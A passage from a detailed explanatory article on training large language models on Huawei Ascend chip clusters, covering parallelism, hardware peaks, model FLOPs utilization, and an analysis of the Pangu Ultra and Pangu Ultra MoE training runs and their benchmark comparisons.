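# Training frontier-scale language models on Huawei Ascend clusters

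## How large models are trained on Ascend chips, and how efficiency is measured

Ascend is a family of chips for training and running neural networks from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company. Huawei calls each chip a neural processing unit (NPU). NPUs do the work that Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) do in most of the world's AI data centres. The United States restricts the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, so Chinese developers of large language models have a strong reason to want a domestic substitute. Ascend is probably the most widely deployed substitute, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has traced the chips' specifications through technical documents.

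The evidence on how well Ascend chips train large models is mixed. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, reports training a large language model on 8,192 Ascend chips at over 52% of their theoretical speed. The team's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports training a much bigger model of a different design on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their theoretical speed. In the same year, the press reported that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, had tried to train a model on Ascend chips and could not complete the run.

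Both accounts can be true because the percentage, model FLOPs utilization (MFU), measures how fast a cluster computes while it is running. It doesn't measure whether the training run finishes or whether the resulting model is good.

### What a training step does

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, which are mostly held in large matrices and stacked in layers. In each training step, the cluster passes a batch of text through the layers and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position. It compares the predictions with the real text, then works backwards through the layers to compute how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. These values are called gradients. An update rule, the optimizer, then uses them to shift each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. For most of its training, Pangu Ultra processed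 2,048 sequences of about 4,000 tokens per step, so training on 13.2 trillion tokens took roughly 1.7 million steps.

A single chip could not train Pangu Ultra. Its 135 billion parameters take up 270 GB at two bytes each, and each chip in its cluster has 64 GB of memory. The optimizer usually stores another 12 bytes per parameter (a high-precision copy and two running averages). The total is about 1.9 TB, or the memory of some thirty chips, before any text is loaded. Speed is the larger obstacle, since one chip at full speed would need centuries to process the training text. Thousands of chips therefore share the work. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the chips must exchange results at every step before any can continue, and the slowest chip or link limits the speed of the whole cluster.

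### Dividing the work among chips

Engineers divide the work among chips in four main ways, usually combining several. The relevant differences are how much data the chips exchange and how often.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients. This transfer is large, but it happens once per step, and much of it can overlap with computation.

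Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across several chips, so that each chip does part of the same multiplication. The chips must exchange and combine their intermediate results several times within every layer, and computation stalls until those results arrive.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each layer contains many separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so each of these layers has to send tokens to their experts and return the results. Which experts a token goes to depends on the text, so an expert that receives too many tokens can keep the other chips waiting.

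Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on successive groups of chips, or stages. Only the results at the boundary between two stages have to cross the network, which is cheap. The price is idle time. A stage has nothing to do until the one before it has finished, so engineers cut the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another, like cars on an assembly line. Even then the last stages stand idle at the start of each step and the early ones towards its end. This idle time is the pipeline bubble. With *p* stages and *n* microbatches, under the common schedule in which each stage alternates forward and backward passes, its share of the total is

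(*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *n*).

With eight stages and 16 microbatches, the bubble takes up 7/23 of the time, or 30%. More microbatches would shrink it, but adding copies of the model as the cluster grows leaves fewer microbatches for each copy, because the batch cannot grow freely without harming learning. Giving each chip several thin slices of the network instead of one thick one partly solves this. With six slices per chip, the bubble falls to 7/(7 + 96), or 6.8%, but the chips must transfer data more often. These are Pangu Ultra's settings, and the results agree with the 30.45% and 6.8% that the Pangu team reports.

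Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that data and pipeline parallelism send modest traffic between servers, which an ordinary data-centre network can carry. Tensor and expert parallelism need frequent, fine-grained exchanges with little delay, so many operators confine them to a single server.

### The 910B cluster and the supernode

That confinement is a real handicap on the Ascend 910B, which Huawei has probably marketed since 2023. Pangu Ultra's cluster, whose description fits this chip, has eight NPUs in each server, or node, and Huawei's HCCS links connect each NPU directly to the other seven. Data moves between nodes at 200 gigabits per second, or 25 GB/s, over RoCE, which lets machines access each other's memory over Ethernet. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives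 392 GB/s for the links inside a node. Data therefore moves between nodes at something like a tenth of the speed it does inside one, depending on how the two directions of traffic are counted.

The Pangu team laid out its dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) to suit the slow network between nodes. It used eight-way tensor parallelism inside each node, eight pipeline stages across nodes, and 128 copies of the model, for a total of 8,192 chips. A large mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is harder to fit. Pangu Ultra MoE spreads its experts over 32 chips, so tokens have to cross the slow network in every layer that has experts. The team notes that Ascend chips have a lot of computing power relative to their communication and memory bandwidth.

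Huawei's 910C puts two identical dies, or pieces of silicon, into one package with 128 GB of memory. Its supernode, which Huawei calls a SuperPoD, joins 384 of these packages and 192 general-purpose processors across 48 nodes. The nodes fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold only switches. The hardware's product name is Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, and CloudMatrix 384 is the cloud service that runs on it. The supernode's internal network, the Unified Bus, is almost as fast between nodes as within them. Zuo and colleagues report that communication between nodes loses under 3% of bandwidth and adds less than a microsecond of delay. This means tensor and expert parallelism can extend over hundreds of chips.

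This moves the limit but doesn't remove it, because traffic between supernodes still goes over RoCE and a large training run needs many supernodes. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says the design substitutes quantity for quality, using five times as many chips to make up for each having a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

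CANN, the software for Ascend chips, is Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. It comprises the driver, the runtime, libraries of operations, and HCCL, the library that handles exchanges among chips. Developers can use CANN through MindSpore, Huawei's training framework, or through PyTorch, the usual framework elsewhere. PyTorch needs an adapter, torch_npu, which translates its operations into CANN's, as *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains. For both Pangu models, Huawei used its own MindSpeed platform with Megatron, a framework that originated at Nvidia.

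Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, describe moving existing programs to Ascend as "almost friction-free". Blablová and Rahman, writing for the research group Epoch AI, report developers' complaints about bugs, poor documentation and frequent crashes. They add that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help port training code and keep it running, which seems inconsistent with Zuo and colleagues' description. Huawei's Pangu team has such engineering expertise in house, so its success is weaker evidence of what an outside customer can do.

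### How fast an Ascend chip is on paper

Utilization is calculated against a theoretical peak, and sources give several different peaks for Ascend. The figures below are in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) for 16-bit arithmetic (FP16 and BF16), the usual precision for training. The supernode's total comes from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by Huawei's Eric Xu (2025), who did not state the precision; SemiAnalysis gives the total as dense BF16. The highest figure for the 910C comes from the technology site Tom's Hardware.

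| Chip | Published 16-bit peak | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 910B, by model | 280, 313 and up to 400 TFLOPS | CSET |
| 910B | 376 TFLOPS | Blablová and Rahman |
| 910C | 752 TFLOPS | Blablová and Rahman |
| 910C | up to 800 TFLOPS | Tom's Hardware |
| 384 × 910C | up to 300,000 TFLOPS (781 per chip) | Xu |

Differences in core count and, probably, rounding explain most of the scatter in the peak figures. CSET calculates a 910B's peak by multiplying 8,704 operations per clock cycle per core by the number of cores and the clock speed. At 1.8 GHz, 20 cores give 313 TFLOPS and 24 cores give 376. The 910B2 has 24 cores, according to *ENEC* (2026), and so does each of the 910C's two dies, which gives the 910C a peak of 752 TFLOPS. Zuo and colleagues' results support this figure. They report 6,688 tokens per second per chip and 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOPS, which implies a peak of about 1,500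 TFLOPS at 8-bit precision and hence about 750 at 16-bit. So 752 looks like the best figure for the 910C, and 781 and 800 appear to have been rounded up.

CSET also found that Huawei changed how it calculates peak performance between chip generations. For the first Ascend 910, it counted only the matrix units, which do nearly all the arithmetic in training. For the 910B, it also counted the vector units, which handle element-by-element operations. The new method would have raised the older chip's peak from 320 to 340 TFLOPS.

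A 910C package contains two dies, so a count of "chips" may refer to either packages or dies. Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* documentation lists two processors per module and 16 per node, whereas Zuo and colleagues count eight NPUs per node. By the documentation's count, a supernode has 768 processors. CSET noticed that Huawei's documents for the top 910C model first listed 50 cores and later 24, and interpreted this as a retreat to the 910B's level. But one die has 24 cores, so the documents may simply have switched to per-die figures. Calculating MFU from the number of dies and the peak performance of a whole package gives half the correct value.

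### Model FLOPs utilization

MFU is the arithmetic that the model requires each second, as a share of what the cluster could do in theory:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second)

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes twice as many operations because it computes gradients both for the parameters and for the values that flow between layers. The total is therefore six operations per parameter per token. An MoE model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only these active parameters count.

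Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the ones before it, requires additional compute that grows with the length of the text. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows Google's report on its PaLM model and adds 12 × layers × layer width × sequence length to the compute for each token. The usual estimate of a run's total training compute leaves out this term and is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

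A cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 400 TFLOPS, might train a model with 10 billion active parameters at 2 million tokens per second. Excluding attention, the model needs 60 billion operations per token, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ per second. The cluster's peak is 4 × 10¹⁷ per second, so the MFU, the ratio of the two, is 30%. Training on a trillion tokens requires 6 × 10²² operations, which would take this cluster just under six days.

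No training system gets near 100% of its chips' peak performance. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by SemiAnalysis in which Nvidia's H100 reached 70% to 75% of its peak on matrix multiplication alone, with no network delays. Given that limit, 52% is high for a whole training system.

The MFU depends on which peak is used. If each 910B in a cluster does 150 TFLOPS of useful work, the MFU is 48% with a peak of 313, 40% with 376 and 37.5% with 400. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, always uses the BF16 peak as the denominator. This convention is sensible, but it is awkward for training in 8-bit arithmetic, which Huawei's newer Ascend 950 supports. The Ascend 950 cluster service went on sale overseas on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei's published specifications for a cabinet of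 64 training chips come to 486 TFLOPS per chip at 16-bit precision and 919 at 8-bit, so using the 8-bit peak instead of the 16-bit one nearly halves the MFU.

How attention is counted can matter just as much. For a model of Pangu Ultra's shape, the attention term adds 7% to the count at 4,000 tokens of context, and at 128,000 it is more than twice the rest of the count combined. The formula counts every pair of tokens, although a language model needs only about half of them because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *ForgeTrain* (2026) reports an exact count for a 130-million-parameter model on Ascend, in which attention makes up 26.5% of the arithmetic. The American company Reflection leaves attention out of the count in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), where it amounts to about 2%.

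The same report gives an unusually frank account of downtime, on Nvidia hardware. Reflection pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. MFU was 21% in steady running but averaged 18%, because training took about half an hour to return to full speed after each restart. The run had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that survived into the final model. By the 6*ND* rule, the run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 13% of what the GPUs could have done in that time. MFU doesn't measure whether work is kept, so even an abandoned run can have a high one. In this case, relying on the 21% alone would overestimate the cluster's output by more than half.

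Utilization is also the same whether a cluster multiplies matrices correctly or incorrectly. Software for new chips does contain such faults. Reflection found a correctness problem in a widely used attention routine when it moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Training can also go wrong when every chip works correctly. The Pangu team warns that loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error, can irreparably damage a model. The team also found that letting overloaded experts discard tokens made MoE training faster but the resulting model worse, and decided against it.

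### Why pre-training is the hardest test

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, and inference is the use of the finished model. Successful post-training or inference on Ascend is much weaker evidence that the chips can train frontier-scale models than a completed pre-training run is.

Unlike training, inference needs no gradients or optimizer. Each copy of the model runs independently on anything from a few chips to a few hundred, so a fault stops only one copy. The Pangu team found in simulations that training is limited mostly by computing speed and inference by memory bandwidth. Inference also tolerates lower precision better, and Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on Ascend in 8-bit integers with little loss of accuracy. Inference is still not easy, however. Kun Tan, who directs a software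 laboratory at Huawei, told a Paris workshop that a production trial reached only about half the benchmarked throughput (Tan, 2025, *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*).

Post-training starts from a model that already works, and the part of it that resembles pre-training can be fairly small. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes a post-training job on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The total number of chips can overstate how much of a job resembles pre-training. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. That was far more than it used for pre-training, but most of those GPUs were running inference to produce the attempts, and only some 1,600 to 2,100 were training in lockstep, as in pre-training. Reflection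 could repair a fault among the inference machines on the spot, but a fault in the trainer meant restarting the job from a saved copy.

In pre-training, the whole cluster trains the model for weeks. Beam's run stopped about once every five hours. At the same rate per chip, a 1,000-chip job would stop about every 31 hours and a 50,000-chip job about every 38 minutes, which is less time than Beam's cluster typically needed to restart and return to full speed. Larger pre-training runs therefore need more reliable chips and faster recovery.

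*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers in June 2026 as successful in inference but struggling with training. Large customers had planned for this weakness in training a year earlier. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent intended to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

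## Pangu Ultra: a dense model on 8,192 Ascend chips

Two years before Pangu Ultra, Huawei trained a model with 1.085 trillion parameters on 329 billion tokens, using 512 of its own Ascend 910 chips, the generation before the 910B (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *PanGu-Σ*). The run was much smaller than the parameter count suggests, because each token used about 13 billion parameters. Only the top eight of the model's 40 layers had experts, 640 in each, and each token went to one expert in each of those layers. By the 6*ND* rule, the whole run took about 2.6 × 10²² operations. Training also started from the parameters of PanGu-α, an earlier Huawei model with 13 billion parameters.

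Most of the chips' computing capacity went unused. The model and its optimizer data did not fit in the memory of 512 chips, so Ren and colleagues kept the optimizer data on the host servers and computed the updates there, which meant moving a lot of data over a slow link. They made training 6.3 times faster by transferring and updating only the experts in use. Even then, the cluster processed only 69,905 tokens a second, or about 11 TFLOPS of useful arithmetic per chip. This is 3% of the 320 TFLOPS that CSET gives for the fastest first-generation 910. At that speed, training on 329 billion tokens would take 54 days, but pre-training lasted about 100, which may be partly due to restarts.

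*Pangu Ultra*, from April 2025, describes a model with an eighth as many parameters and a far larger computation. The model is dense, with 135 billion parameters in 94 layers, and the Pangu team pre-trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 NPUs. Its training compute was

6 × (135 × 10⁹) × (13.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or about 400 times that of PanGu-Σ. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10²⁵ and marks the figure as high-precision, although an estimate of this kind starts from the parameter and token counts that Huawei published. The Pangu team puts its compute at about 29% of what Meta spent on Llama 3.1 405B, which agrees with Epoch AI's 3.8 × 10²⁵ for that model.

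Pangu Ultra's training run was large by the standards of April 2025, but not frontier-scale. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twice as much training compute as Pangu Ultra, and that xAI's Grok-3 used more than 40 times as much as Pangu Ultra.

### From 43% to 52% utilization

The pipeline bubble was the biggest obstacle to using the chips well. Each step processed 2,048 sequences across 128 copies of the model, so each copy had only 16 microbatches of one sequence, which would have made the bubble 30.4%. Dividing the network into thinner slices, six per chip, cut it to 6.8%. The eight pipeline stages had 48 slices in total, with room for two layers in each, so the model's 94 layers left two places empty. Those gaps probably balance the extra work of the input and output layers.

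These figures apply to most of the run, but for the first 1.2 trillion tokens the batch was only 1,024 sequences, or eight per copy. If the layout was the same then, the bubble was 12.7% even with the thin slices.

With the smaller bubble and the load balanced across the slices, the team measured an MFU of about 43%. They report no MFU for the system without the slices, but the formula gives a rough estimate. Cutting the bubble from 30.4% to 6.8% raises the share of time chips can work from 69.6% to 93.2%, a gain of 34%. Without the slices, the MFU would therefore have been around 32%, or a little more because there would have been fewer transfers between chips.

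The team then raised the MFU from 43% to over 52% with a series of software changes. It calls this a 9% relative improvement, but that must be a slip, because the gain is nine percentage points, or about 21% in relative terms.

One of the changes reduces the stalls before and after each shared matrix multiplication in tensor parallelism. Huawei's MC2 (merged compute and communication) splits the multiplication and the data exchange into small pieces and runs them as a single operation, so a chip can multiply one piece while the next is in transit. This suits Pangu Ultra particularly well because the team used tensor parallelism in every layer.

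NPU Fusion Attention does for Ascend roughly what FlashAttention does for Nvidia's GPUs. It computes attention in one fused operation, which greatly reduces memory traffic. A training sequence usually contains several unrelated documents, and the team did not want tokens in one document to attend to tokens in another. The usual way to prevent this is a mask, a grid with an entry for every pair of tokens. At a context of 128K tokens, the grid for one sequence has about 17 billion entries. Huawei's operator avoids building the full mask by reusing a 2,048 by 2,048 template and taking a list of the documents' lengths.

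The team also fused many smaller operations, including normalization, the activation function, position encoding, gradient accumulation and the transfers between pipeline stages. Each fusion avoids an extra memory access or the overhead of launching a separate program on the chip.

The remaining changes concern long sequences. To train on sequences of 128,000 tokens, the team divided each one among several chips. Later tokens attend to more text than earlier ones, so an even split gives some chips much more work than others. Megatron's standard solution is to give each chip an early chunk and a late one, but this doesn't balance the work when a sequence contains separate documents, because the work per token resets at each document boundary. The Pangu team therefore paired early and late chunks within each document.

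The paper does not break down the nine-point gain by change. The work on long sequences could not have added much to the average, since the team trained on 12 of the 13.2 trillion tokens at a context of about 4,000. A single MFU also cannot describe the whole run, because the team must have arranged the cluster differently for the 128,000-token phase, when a batch had only 96 sequences, too few to give each of 128 copies of the model its own.

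Readers also can't recompute the 52%, because the paper gives neither the tokens per second nor the peak the team used as the denominator. The paper cites the specifications of Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 server. Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), published a month later, gives 256 TFLOPS for one accelerator in that server. This is lower than any published peak for the 910B, which range from 280 to 400, and the team may have carried it over from the older Ascend 910. If the team also used 256 for Pangu Ultra, the real MFU was about 43% with a true peak of 313, or 35% with a true peak of 376.

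Whether the team included attention in the calculation matters less. If it did, leaving attention out would lower the 52% figure to about 49% at the usual context length.

Depending on the chip's peak speed, 52% utilization corresponds to between 1.3 and 2.1 million tokens per second for the whole cluster, or 73 to 114 days of uninterrupted training. A reported throughput figure would have removed most of this uncertainty. Even the lowest speed means 133 TFLOPS of useful work per chip, about 12 times what PanGu-Σ got from the older generation. That comparison favors the newer run, because PanGu-Σ was short of memory and had to rely on its host servers.

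### Loss spikes and hardware faults

Pangu Ultra has 94 layers, and very deep models are prone to loss spikes. The Pangu team reports that the model's pre-training had none, and credits two changes to its design.

Each layer of a language model has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward network. The model keeps a running vector for each token, and each block adds its output to that vector. In the usual design, the model normalizes the vector (rescales it to a standard size) before it enters a block, but doesn't normalize the block's output. If the outputs of some blocks grow or fluctuate, the gradients fluctuate too. An existing remedy, the sandwich norm, also normalizes the output. But Pangu Ultra's 94 layers contain 188 blocks, and the sum of their outputs can still become unstable even if each output has a standard size.

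The team's depth-scaled sandwich norm makes each contribution smaller the deeper the model is. With **h** for the running vector, each block performs the update

**h** ← **h** + Norm(γ, Block(Norm(**h**))), where γ starts at *c*/√*L*.

Here *L* is the number of layers and γ is a scale that the model adjusts during training. The constant *c* is 0.283 for attention blocks and 0.432 for feed-forward blocks, so in Pangu Ultra γ starts at about 0.029 and 0.045. The formula uses a square root because random contributions partly cancel. If *L* independent contributions each have a standard deviation of *c*/√*L*, their sum has a standard deviation of *c*, whatever the depth. At the start of training, the combined contribution of all 188 blocks to each token's vector should then have a standard deviation of about 0.52, almost the same as the 0.5 the team chose for the initial token vectors.

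The other change, TinyInit, concerns the random values that the parameters have before training. The team draws them with a standard deviation of

√(1/(2*dL*)),

where *d* is the width of the model, 12,288 for Pangu Ultra. A common choice is √(2/(5*d*)), which takes no account of depth and would be nearly nine times as large here. Developers often shrink the values by √*L* as well, but only in the matrices that write to the running vector. For those matrices TinyInit is actually slightly larger than the usual value. The main novelty is that it applies the depth scaling to the other matrices too.

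To test the normalization, the team trained two versions of a 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens with the same settings. The version with the usual design had marked loss spikes, while the one with the new normalization did not. The new version also scored higher, with 0.45 against 0.42 on a set of English benchmarks and 0.54 against 0.52 on a Chinese set. A small 94-layer model still had some spikes with the plain sandwich norm but none with the depth-scaled version. TinyInit raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.473 to 0.502 in models compared after 102 billion tokens.

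These are sensible experiments, but the paper shows only one run for each design. The identical settings may also have favoured the new design, since a model with the usual normalization might have trained smoothly at a lower learning rate.

Better evidence comes from outside Huawei. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, used a simplified version of the depth-scaled norm, without TinyInit, in a 400-billion-parameter MoE model and had no loss spikes over 17 trillion tokens. The norm was not the only reason, because their early attempts had unstable routing of tokens to experts and they added several other stabilizing measures. But they trained on 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs, which suggests that the technique is useful for training deep models on any hardware. The extra normalization does slow the model when it is in use. *Pangu Light* (2025) reports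 that removing it from a finished 38-billion-parameter Pangu model raised the model's speed on Ascend chips by up to 6%.

So the smooth loss curve is mostly evidence about the model's design. It also makes gross numerical errors in the chips or the software unlikely, which is useful to know on a young platform. But it provides almost no information about how often the hardware broke down. When a chip fails, engineers restart the job from a saved copy and the loss continues from where it was, so a run with 500 crashes can have the same curve as a run with none. Sirovatka and colleagues saw no loss spikes on their new Nvidia machines, despite recurrent GPU faults that firmware updates gradually reduced.

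The Pangu team doesn't report the number of failures or restarts, the elapsed time or the share of work lost. If its cluster had stopped as often per chip as the Nvidia cluster that Reflection used for Beam, it would have stopped about six times a day, or roughly 450 to 700 times over the run. The real number could be well above or below that. Ren and colleagues were more open about such problems in 2023. A single saved copy of PanGu-Σ took up 10 TB, and uploading all its parts at once saturated the network and made training fail, so they staggered the uploads.

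### Benchmark scores

The Pangu team compares its model, before any post-training, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 on 28 benchmarks. Some of the margins are too large to believe. On RACE-High, a set of reading-comprehension questions from Chinese high-school English exams, Pangu Ultra scores 97.0 and the other models score between 50.3 and 56.8.

This seems to be because the scores come from different tests. All 84 scores for the other models match those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek measured with its own internal software. The Pangu team evidently copied them and added a column for its own model.

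*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to score a multiple-choice question. In cloze scoring, the tester appends each answer to the question separately and takes the one to which the model gives the highest probability, so the model never sees the options together. In lettered scoring, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, treats scores from different papers as incomparable unless these details are known. DeepSeek scored RACE by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, and its low results appear to result from cloze scoring. The Pangu team instead compared its model's answers with the correct ones.

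Huawei's later paper *Pangu Pro MoE* supports this explanation. It includes a similar table with four non-Huawei models, which score between 88.9 and 93.0 on RACE-High. One of them is Qwen2.5 32B, a smaller version of the Qwen model in the Pangu Ultra comparison.

| Benchmark | Pangu Ultra | Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek's test | Qwen2.5 32B, Huawei's later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-High | 97.0 | 50.3 | 93.0 |
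| RACE-Middle | 97.0 | 68.1 | 95.3 |
| C3 (Chinese reading) | 99.0 | 76.7 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag | 99.0 | 84.8 | 93.1 |
| PIQA | 98.0 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 85.0 | 84.2 |
| DROP | 61.0 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is very unlikely to be so much better at reading comprehension than the 72-billion one. On the first five benchmarks, most of Pangu Ultra's apparent lead disappears when Huawei tested both models. On RACE-High, the lead shrinks from 47 points to four. MMLU is probably a fairer guide. On that benchmark, Pangu Ultra is about level with Qwen2.5 72B and slightly behind DeepSeek-V3, which scored 87.1.

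On DROP, by contrast, Pangu Ultra scored 61.0, about 20 points below the weakest of the three comparison models. The benchmark asks for short answers that require some counting or arithmetic over a passage. The team doesn't discuss the result. Pangu Pro MoE, which uses only 16 billion parameters per token, scored 81.1 on DROP, so a fault in how the team extracted or scored Pangu Ultra's answers is at least as likely as a real weakness in reading.

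Thirteen of Pangu Ultra's 28 scores are whole numbers, which is also odd. With scores given to one decimal place, about three would be expected by chance, and only nine of DeepSeek's 84 scores are whole numbers. Perhaps the team ran some benchmarks on samples of 100 questions. On a sample of that size, a score of 97 has a standard error of 1.7 points, and a score of 61 has a standard error of almost five.

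The training data may also have helped. About a fifth of the last 0.4 trillion tokens was instruction data, for which the team compiled its own question banks with worked answers. Many developers do this, but it blurs the line between a pre-trained model and a post-trained one. To reduce the problem of test questions leaking into training data, the team built a modified version of the BIG-bench benchmark, but it used that version in the TinyInit experiment and not in the main comparison.

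The results after post-training look more solid. Pangu Ultra scored 80.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 for DeepSeek-R1, and 74.2 against 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. AIME has 30 problems, so one point is less than a third of a problem, and Pangu Ultra looks roughly level with R1. That was an achievement only three months after R1 came out. However, Pangu Ultra needs much more computation per token, because it uses 135 billion parameters for each one, while R1's base model uses 37 billion.

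Clark (2025), a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, called Pangu Ultra "a good but not world-leading model" in his newsletter *Import AI 409* and found the chips it was trained on more interesting than the model itself. His assessment seems about right, even allowing for the flattering table. A badly broken training run would not have produced a model that could reach R1's level. This assumes that the parameters really came from this run, and there were later doubts about whether Huawei trained all its Pangu models from scratch.

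### What outsiders could check

In April 2025 Huawei offered the model and the training system only to its commercial customers. Without the parameters, other researchers could not rerun the benchmarks under equal conditions, which would have quickly settled the question of RACE-High. They could still check the paper's arithmetic, and apart from a small error involving the 9% figure, the pipeline-bubble and compute figures are consistent.

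The software was easier to examine. Huawei publishes documentation for MC2 and the attention operator. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for understanding and generating images that other developers trained entirely on Ascend chips, using the same attention operator. They had to rebuild the mixture-of-experts code because the original was written for GPUs.

A customer with a large enough Ascend cluster could test the 52% utilization figure by measuring training speed over a few hundred steps on random text. The paper gives the model dimensions, batch size and parallel layout needed to do this. Checking the hardware's reliability would require either a run of several months or Huawei's logs.

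Huawei has since become more open with its models. According to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026), the company released the parameters, inference code and a technical report for openPangu-2.0-Pro, a 505-billion-parameter model that Huawei says it pre-trained entirely on the 910B. Anyone with enough hardware can now test how good the model is, but they can't tell from the model itself how many chips trained it, how fast they ran or how often they failed.

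## Pangu Ultra MoE: 718 billion parameters at 30% utilization

In May 2025, a month after Pangu Ultra, the Pangu team described Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters but uses only 39 billion of them for each token. Pangu Ultra, a dense model, uses all 135 billion of its parameters for each token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports an MFU of 30.0% and a speed of 1.46 million tokens per second on about 6,000 Ascend chips, evidently 910Bs. The team had started from 18.9% and 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips.

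### Why experts are hard on this hardware

Pangu Ultra MoE does less than a third as much arithmetic per token as the dense Pangu Ultra, but at 14 bytes per parameter, the model and its optimizer data take up about 10 TB, compared with 1.9 TB for the dense model. The chips therefore have less computing to do while they wait for data. This suits the 910B poorly, because it has a lot of computing power relative to its bandwidth.

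Most of the extra traffic comes from the experts. Each MoE layer has 256 of them, and each token goes to eight, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The team put eight whole experts on each chip, so one layer's experts occupy 32 chips across four servers. About six of a token's eight experts are therefore on other servers, reached over a 25 GB/s link.

Memory is the next constraint. Chips must store many intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. Sorting tokens by expert takes more memory, because a token sent to eight experts appears eight times. The simplest remedy is to discard a layer's results and recompute them later. This adds roughly a second forward pass, or a third more arithmetic, none of which counts towards MFU.

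Uneven demand for the experts causes further waiting.

### Choosing the model's shape by simulation

The team chose the basic design by training small models with about 20 billion parameters, 1.6 billion of them active. With the number of active parameters held constant, using 256 experts gave a clearly lower training loss than using 64 or 128, and using 512 reduced it little further. Adding a shared expert helped slightly.

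To choose the model's overall shape, the team wrote a simulator that predicts how long a training step takes for a given model and way of dividing it among chips. It starts from the speed of individual operations on the 910B and adds the time for communication and memory access. The team used it to compare about 10,000 configurations, for inference as well as training, and shortlisted eight. The chosen design has 61 layers and a width of 7,680, which means each token is represented by a vector of 7,680 numbers as it passes through the layers.

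Another of the eight finalists has the same shape as DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 256 experts of the same size. Pangu Ultra MoE is essentially that design made 7% wider, which raises the parameter count from DeepSeek's 671 billion to 718 billion. So the search mostly confirmed that a known design, slightly adjusted, suits the 910B.

Width helps because wider matrix multiplications do more arithmetic per byte of data the chip fetches. The 910B's matrix units multiply 16-by-16 blocks of numbers, so the team made every dimension a multiple of 256, which still divides into whole blocks after the matrices are split among eight chips.

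The model's 61 layers fit the pipeline, which has 16 stages with two slices each and room for two layers per slice. Together with an extra layer that learns to predict further tokens ahead, they fill 31 of the 32 slices. The last slice holds the output layer and the loss calculation, which together take about as long as one and a half ordinary layers.

It is less clear how far the simulator can be trusted. In a test on 128 chips, it predicted 3.03 seconds for a step that took 3.40. For the full model, it predicted 15.49 seconds against a measured 17.20, which the team reports as 90.1% accuracy. The team ran the full-model simulation after measuring the real training step, so the result is a check on the method rather than a forecast.

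Both predictions are about 10% too fast, because the simulator assumes that work divides perfectly and that communication never slows it down. Some finalists differed by as little as 4%, so a simulator with 10% errors may not rank them correctly, although a bias shared by all candidates would not affect their ranking.

The simulator also can't predict how well a model of a given shape will learn. The paper cites a rule of thumb for balancing depth and width, which suggests about 70 layers for a model 7,680 wide. The chosen model is somewhat shallower, and the paper does not test whether this reduces its quality.

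### Hiding the traffic between experts

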